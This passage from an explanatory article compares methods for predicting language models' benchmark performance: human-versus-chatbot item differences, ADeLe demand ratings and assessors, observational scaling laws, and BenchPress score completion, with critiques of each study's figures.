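These findings are strong evidence against giving language models human personality scores, but weaker evidence about abilities. Unlike a mathematics test, a personality questionnaire relies on the model's description of itself and has no correct answers. The failure of the four CHC abilities in Ilić and Gignac's data is more relevant, though nine of their 12 tests came from a single benchmark.

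### Questions that are hard for people and easy for chatbots

More direct evidence comes from giving people and models the same exam. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared 931 students with six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 22 high-school chemistry questions. They ran each chatbot 20 times. The students' average was 71% and the chatbots' was 76%, but individual questions produced very different results:

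| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates is about −0.07, so knowing which questions students got wrong most often is almost no help in predicting which ones the chatbots got wrong most often.

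Zeinfeld and colleagues then ran a *differential item functioning* analysis, which test makers use to detect unfair questions. They compared students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the exam and checked whether one group did better on a given question. With the stricter of their two methods, they found a meaningful difference on ten of the 22 questions. Four favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students.

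Students and chatbots can get the same mark in chemistry for different reasons, and the same mark may lead to different expectations about how each will do on the next question. But the exam included figures and images, so some of the gaps may come from trouble with images rather than chemistry. The 120 chatbot results also come from only six systems, half of them older versions.

Romero and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite earlier experiments on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which people and AI systems both failed more often as difficulty increased. They think this will generally hold if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. The two findings are compatible because all 22 chemistry questions are at about the same school level, whereas ADeLe's items range from naming a capital city to expert problems. People and models will agree much more about what is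 hard over that wider range. How hard people find a question is therefore probably a decent guide to its broad level of difficulty for models, but a poor guide to how it compares with other questions at that level.

### Anchoring the levels to the world's population

ADeLe's levels already refer to the share of people who can solve an item, but only through a rule of thumb. Romero and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, tried to replace it with data. They define an item's level as

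level = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and *B* is the factor by which this share falls from one level to the next. The rule of thumb sets *B* to 10 on every scale. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate value for each.

Different values of *B* can change what a profile means. Suppose half the world's population can solve level 2 items on one scale, but only one person in 25 can on another. *B* is then about 1.4 on the first scale and 5 on the second. At level 4, one person in four would succeed on the first scale and one in 625 on the second. A model with an ability of 4 on both scales would look equally good at both in a chart, even though far fewer people reach that level on the second.

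Romero and colleagues took human results from five public sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a set of open cognitive tests called ICAR, the British health study UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, which researchers built for testing language models. None of these covers a representative sample of humanity, so the team used a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. They gave the model the question, a description of a particular group that had answered it, and the share of that group that got it right. The estimates took into account age, access to education, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

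Romero and colleagues checked this method on the tests that recorded participants' demographics. They had the language model estimate the full sample's results from those of a smaller group, such as one age group, and compared the estimates with the real results. With the best instructions, the errors were low and the estimates mostly preserved the order of difficulty. But the full samples are far from representative of the world's population, so this check can't show whether the estimates for that population are right. A language model may well be less accurate about the abilities of people who rarely appear in its training data, and the available tests also tend to miss these people.

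After the adjustment, current AI systems were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This result is plausible and more meaningful than a comparison of unadjusted levels. The analysts who compared 21 models with 13- and 14-year-olds left out the extrapolation to the world's population because they considered it too fragile for now.

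## Extrapolation: predicting results on new tasks and new models

The accounting firm may need any of three forecasts. If it has tried a model on hundreds of invoices and wants to know whether the model will get the next one right, it needs a forecast for a new *item*. If it knows how the model does in mathematics and law but has no results for invoices, it needs a forecast for a new *benchmark*. If it has tested several models on its invoices and a developer releases another, it needs a forecast for a new *model*.

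A method that works for new models may not work for new tasks. Using discovered factors, evaluators can estimate a new model's factor scores from a few benchmark results, but they can't predict results on a new benchmark until some models have taken it. Evaluators can rate the demands of a question that no model has answered, but they have to test a new model on many rated questions before they can use those ratings to predict its results.

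### Predicting single answers

Zhou and colleagues used a separate assessor for each of the 15 language models in the ADeLe study to predict that model's results on individual items. To test predictions on familiar tasks, they withheld a tenth of the items at a time, so the assessor had learned from other items in the same tasks. For unseen tasks, they withheld every item from some of the 63 tasks, and for unseen benchmarks, every item from some of the 20 benchmarks.

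They also trained two kinds of assessor that use the text of a question instead of its demand ratings. One relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained further to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. These are the average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models:

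| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | Large drop |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | Large drop |

On familiar tasks, the assessor that uses demand ratings ranks a solved item above a failed one about 84% of the time. The fine-tuned Llama does just as well, though training it took 300 GPU hours for each model. The assessor that uses demand ratings does better only on new tasks. A likely reason is that a question's wording often reveals which task it comes from, which helps only if the assessor has seen that task before, while a demand for logical reasoning can carry over from one task to another.

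Even a forecaster who knew a model's exact chance of success on every item would have an AUROC below 1, because the outcomes are partly random. If the model had a 90% chance of success on half of the items and a 30% chance on the other half, the forecaster's AUROC would be only 0.81, since the model would fail some of the easier items and solve some of the harder ones. Zhou and colleagues add that errors in the grading and the demand ratings also lower their results, so they think the method could predict better than these figures suggest.

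The same example shows why a high AUROC can be less useful than it looks. If the two halves were two different tasks, predicting each item from the model's average on its task would also give an AUROC of 0.81, without distinguishing easy items from hard ones within either task. Zhou and colleagues compare their assessors with the model's overall average, which gives every item the same predicted chance of success and therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. On familiar tasks, the average for each task would be a much tougher baseline. The firm's items are all invoices, so it would also want the AUROC within a single task.

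The assessors' probabilities were accurate on average. If an assessor gives each of 1,000 items a 70% chance, the model should solve about 700 of them. Predicted and actual success rates typically differed by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks. This accuracy is useful for predicting a total score, but on familiar tasks a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing between items, by always predicting the model's average.

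The decline on unseen benchmarks came mainly from reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many of the 20 benchmarks have demands that hardly overlap with those of the others, so an assessor may face combinations it has never seen. The battery also has too few very hard items to challenge the best models. The second problem is probably worse for the leading models of late 2026, which would fail too few items for an assessor to learn much from.

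The results support a narrower claim than the one in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which is that ability profiles can predict how AI models "will perform on any tasks". All of the unseen tasks were text questions with answers that a computer could check, and the assessors in the table don't use the ability profiles. When Zhou and colleagues predicted from the profiles, using their simple formula for comparing abilities with demands, the average AUROC was 0.757 at the best setting, and the predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points. A firm that compares a published profile with the demands of its invoices should expect an AUROC closer to 0.757 than to 0.838.

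### How much the taxonomy contributes

The assessors might predict well because the 18 scales divide capabilities sensibly, or simply because the ratings show which questions are hard. To find out how much each part of the list contributes, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors on shorter lists and on rival ones:

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
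| All 19 dimensions | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Eleven broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Bloom's taxonomy plus a difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| A single difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
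| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |

Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, has six levels that range from knowledge to evaluation. For the difficulty rating, Zhou and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5. (The supplement's captions for the rival lists seem to swap "task" and "benchmark". The table here follows the ADeLe figures quoted in the same captions, which match the preprint's results.)

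The full list of 18 scales predicts results clearly better than Bloom's taxonomy, so it matters which categories researchers choose. But a single difficulty rating comes much closer to the full list. On unseen benchmarks, its improvement over guessing (0.5) is about four-fifths as large as the full list's, compared with two-thirds on familiar tasks. Most of the ability to predict results on a new benchmark therefore seems to come from knowing how hard each question is overall, with the 18 scales adding a modest improvement. The scales can also suggest why a model will fail, which a difficulty rating can't.

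Three dimensions concern the form and familiarity of a question rather than the capabilities it requires. They reach 0.742 on familiar tasks, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that benchmarks often measure something other than what their developers claim. The same dimensions predict results much less accurately on unseen benchmarks.

An assessor using six dimensions predicts results on unseen benchmarks almost as well as one using all 19. The six are calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. For o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the assessor scores 0.737 with these six, 0.725 with the eleven broad dimensions and 0.672 with the difficulty rating. When Zhou and colleagues added the most useful dimensions one at a time, accuracy on new tasks and benchmarks stopped improving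 after about eight. They suspect overfitting, meaning the assessor learned patterns that hold only in its training data.

The six have a slight unfair advantage, because Zhou and colleagues chose them using assessors trained on all 20 benchmarks, including those they later withheld. Even so, with a gap of 0.005, the firm has little reason to pay for 19 ratings per item if it only wants a forecast.

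Zhou and colleagues would still keep the full list, because the most useful dimensions differ between model families. Logical reasoning ranked second for Meta's Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but outside the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a larger one. For the DeepSeek models, knowledge of natural sciences and spatio-physical reasoning ranked fourth and fifth. A short list chosen for one family might therefore work poorly for another.

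This is a reasonable precaution, although the rankings are less informative than they seem. Zhou and colleagues measured a dimension's usefulness by shuffling its ratings and checking how much the forecasts got worse. If two ratings tend to rise together, the assessor can use either one, so their ranks may differ between families by chance. A better argument for a long list is that the battery is narrow. Mind modelling ranked last of the 19 dimensions, but few of the items require it. A company that wants a model to answer customer complaints shouldn't drop that dimension just because it does little to predict results on mathematics and science questions.

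### From weaker models to stronger ones

Developers usually predict the performance of larger models with *scaling laws*. They train several models of different sizes in the same way and fit a line relating the amount of computation to the error rate, both on logarithmic scales. Few researchers can afford to do this, and the line for one family of models doesn't apply to a family that learns more from the same computation.

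Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead of training their own. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A principal component analysis reduced these to three numbers for each model, which together captured about 97% of the variation. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks and captured nearly 80% on its own. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming.
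2. They related these components to training. Within a family, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation: *S* = *θ* × log(*C*) + *ν*. Here *S* is the capability, *C* the computation, and *θ* and *ν* are constants for that family. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family.
3. They chose a harder task and used the weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve from the three components to the score on that task. All families share this curve, because in this theory they differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability.
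4. They used the curve to predict the scores of stronger models from those models' own results on the standard benchmarks.

Suppose only the first component matters, and a model with capability *S* scores 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*S* − 3))) on a task. One model family has a capability of 1 at 10^22 operations and gains 1 with every tenfold increase. It scores 2% at 10^22 operations, 12% at 10^23, 50% at 10^24 and 88% at 10^25. Someone who tested only the models at 10^23 and 10^25 would see a jump from 12% to 88%. A second, more efficient family has a capability of 1.5 at 10^22 operations and 2.5 at 10^23, so it scores 5% and 27%. These scores fall between the first family's on the same curve, which makes it easier to see that the rise is smooth.

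Researchers had described several such jumps as "emergent" and doubted that anyone could predict them from small models. Ruan and colleagues tested four of these tasks, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the two non-arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B and predicted the results of the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of Llama-2-7B's computation and removed a mathematics benchmark from the standard set, because the forecasts would otherwise have been too easy. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training computation did.

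Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The forecasts were accurate again. This is strong evidence, because they couldn't have adjusted the curves to fit models that didn't exist yet.

The evidence for AI agents is more limited. Ruan and colleagues used models that scored at least 10 percentage points lower to predict the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks, and of GPT-4 on another. Both forecasts were close, but they cover only two models. Programming scores had a lot of weight in the curves, which suggests that the general component alone would not have been enough for these forecasts.

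In these tests, Ruan and colleagues already knew the stronger models' scores on the standard benchmarks. To predict the results of a model that hasn't been trained yet, a developer would have to estimate its capability from its training computation, using the line for its model family. That assumes the developer will keep training models in the same way. A forecast based only on pretraining would probably have missed most of the capability gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same pretraining loss.

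### Filling in missing scores

Newer studies often treat the problem as filling in a table of models and benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, and researchers try to predict the missing ones. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can predict them with one number per model. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) looked for the best number of dimensions and chose two. Their table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks but only 2,604 scores, so more than three-quarters of it is empty.

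BenchPress predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's overall strength, the benchmark's average score and a correction for how well the two match. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above average overall and has a value of 0.5 on a factor that separates programming from mathematics, meaning that it is relatively stronger at programming. If a programming benchmark has a weight of 0.8 on this factor and a mathematics benchmark has −0.8, the corrections are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4. The model should therefore be 1.4 standard deviations above average in programming and 0.6 in mathematics. If both benchmarks have an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the forecasts are 64% and 56%. BenchPress uses two such factors and first stretches the scores near 0% and 100%, much as Kearns's model does.

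When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points. If two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the completed table put them in the right order 92% of the time. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points when it was given the names of the model and the benchmark along with the scores of five similar models, and 4.7 points without the names. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think the names help because GPT-5.5 has learned the models' reputations and may have memorized published results.

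They also simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, they fit the table using only older models, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure is too low because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 scores and they reveal ten, ten of the 25 errors are zero, so the median is the third smallest of the 15 real errors. With one revealed score, the single zero hardly changes the median. Extra scores surely help, but the typical error on a benchmark the model hasn't been run on must be larger than 2.6 points. The same problem affects their claim that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's results to within 3.9 points. They also chose those five using the same table they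 used to measure the error.

Some scores are much easier to predict than others. Forecasts were better when the model resembled others in the table, when many models had scores on the benchmark, and when the older models were fairly recent. Removing closely correlated benchmarks made the forecasts worse, but removing all other benchmarks in the same category, such as the other mathematics tests, made no detectable difference. Correlations between benchmarks therefore matter more than their subjects for predicting total scores. This is a point in favour of discovered factors, though a category may still help to explain a result.

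The first dimension in the table is general capability, with a positive weight on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates benchmarks for programming and long documents from those for competition mathematics and web searches by AI agents. Four of the five models that score highest on the second dimension are versions of Claude. This partly matches Burnham's "Claudiness", which also had very hard mathematics at the end opposite Claude, but had agentic tasks at Claude's end.

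Two dimensions gave the best forecasts, but models may have more than two capabilities. Adding a dimension for a third real capability could make forecasts worse if the table has too few scores to estimate it accurately. Similarly, in ADeLe, six dimensions predict almost as well as 19 on unseen benchmarks. A short list of dimensions can predict most scores but miss a weakness that affects only a few tasks, which may include the firm's invoices.

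BenchPress also can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applies a general-purpose system for completing tables to the same kind of data, including the BenchPress table. The system doesn't need to be retrained for each table, but it also relies on known scores.

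### Comparing the approaches on the same items

The strongest results for the two approaches concern different forecasts:

| Forecast | With demand ratings | With discovered factors |
|---|---|---|
| New item | Rate the item and apply the model's assessor | Other models must have answered the item |
| New benchmark | Rate every item and apply the model's assessor | Some models must have taken the benchmark |
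| New model | The model must first answer many rated items | Scores on a few other benchmarks are enough |

Zhou and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the method by Ruan and colleagues. They say it can use computation to predict total scores on benchmarks already in the analysis, for new models from families already in it. This description is slightly too narrow, because Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results without knowing how much computation OpenAI had used. But the contrast is right. The AUROC of 0.747 is for predicting single answers and the error of 4.6 points is for predicting total scores, so comparing them can't show which method is better.

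*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It estimates a model's score on a large benchmark from a small part of it. Earlier methods choose that part using the results of many older models, for example by applying item response theory to find questions that behave alike. *Scales++* instead has GPT-4o rate each item on 16 of the ADeLe scales and groups items with similar demands. It then runs the new model on one item from each group and weights each answer by the size of its group. It combines this estimate with a second one, made by fitting curves to the new model's answers and using them to predict its results on the remaining items.

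Bean and colleagues needed only one item in 400 to estimate total scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, they used one item in 50, and the error was 2.9 points. An error of that size matters much more for a model that scores 5% than for one that scores 50%. They report that the demand ratings matched or beat the methods that rely on older models, at less than an eighteenth of the initial cost.

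This is good evidence that ratings can replace a large set of earlier results for choosing a few representative questions. It is less informative about new benchmarks, because the model has to answer some of the benchmark's questions first. Bean and colleagues also fitted the rival item response model to data from only about 300 older models. They acknowledge that this is probably too few, but left out a version that uses more than 5,000 because hardly anyone has that much data.

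A fuller comparison would need one table with the answers of, say, 60 models to every item in 30 benchmarks, along with demand ratings for all the items. Researchers would set aside ten benchmarks and the 15 newest models, then use both methods to predict the same total scores. With demand ratings, they would predict the chance of success on each item and take the average. They could then make three comparisons:

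- **Older models on the withheld benchmarks:** The factor method can't start without any scores, so researchers would reveal the results of one model, then three, then eight, to see how many it needs to match the ratings.
- **New models on the other benchmarks:** Both methods would get the new models' answers on the same five benchmarks and predict their scores on the remaining 15.
- **New models on the withheld benchmarks:** This is the hardest forecast, and the one the firm needs if it wants to use a newly released model for work that no benchmark covers.

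The comparison should include a single difficulty rating, since that alone predicted results on unseen benchmarks so well. It should also include a combined method that uses the demand ratings to estimate how a new benchmark relates to the factors, and uses a few of a new model's scores to estimate where it stands on each factor.

The first of these comparisons would help the firm decide whether to rate its invoices or test models on them. If the factor method needed results from only three models to match the ratings, the firm could try three models on a sample of its invoices. If the method needed 20, rating the invoices would probably be cheaper.
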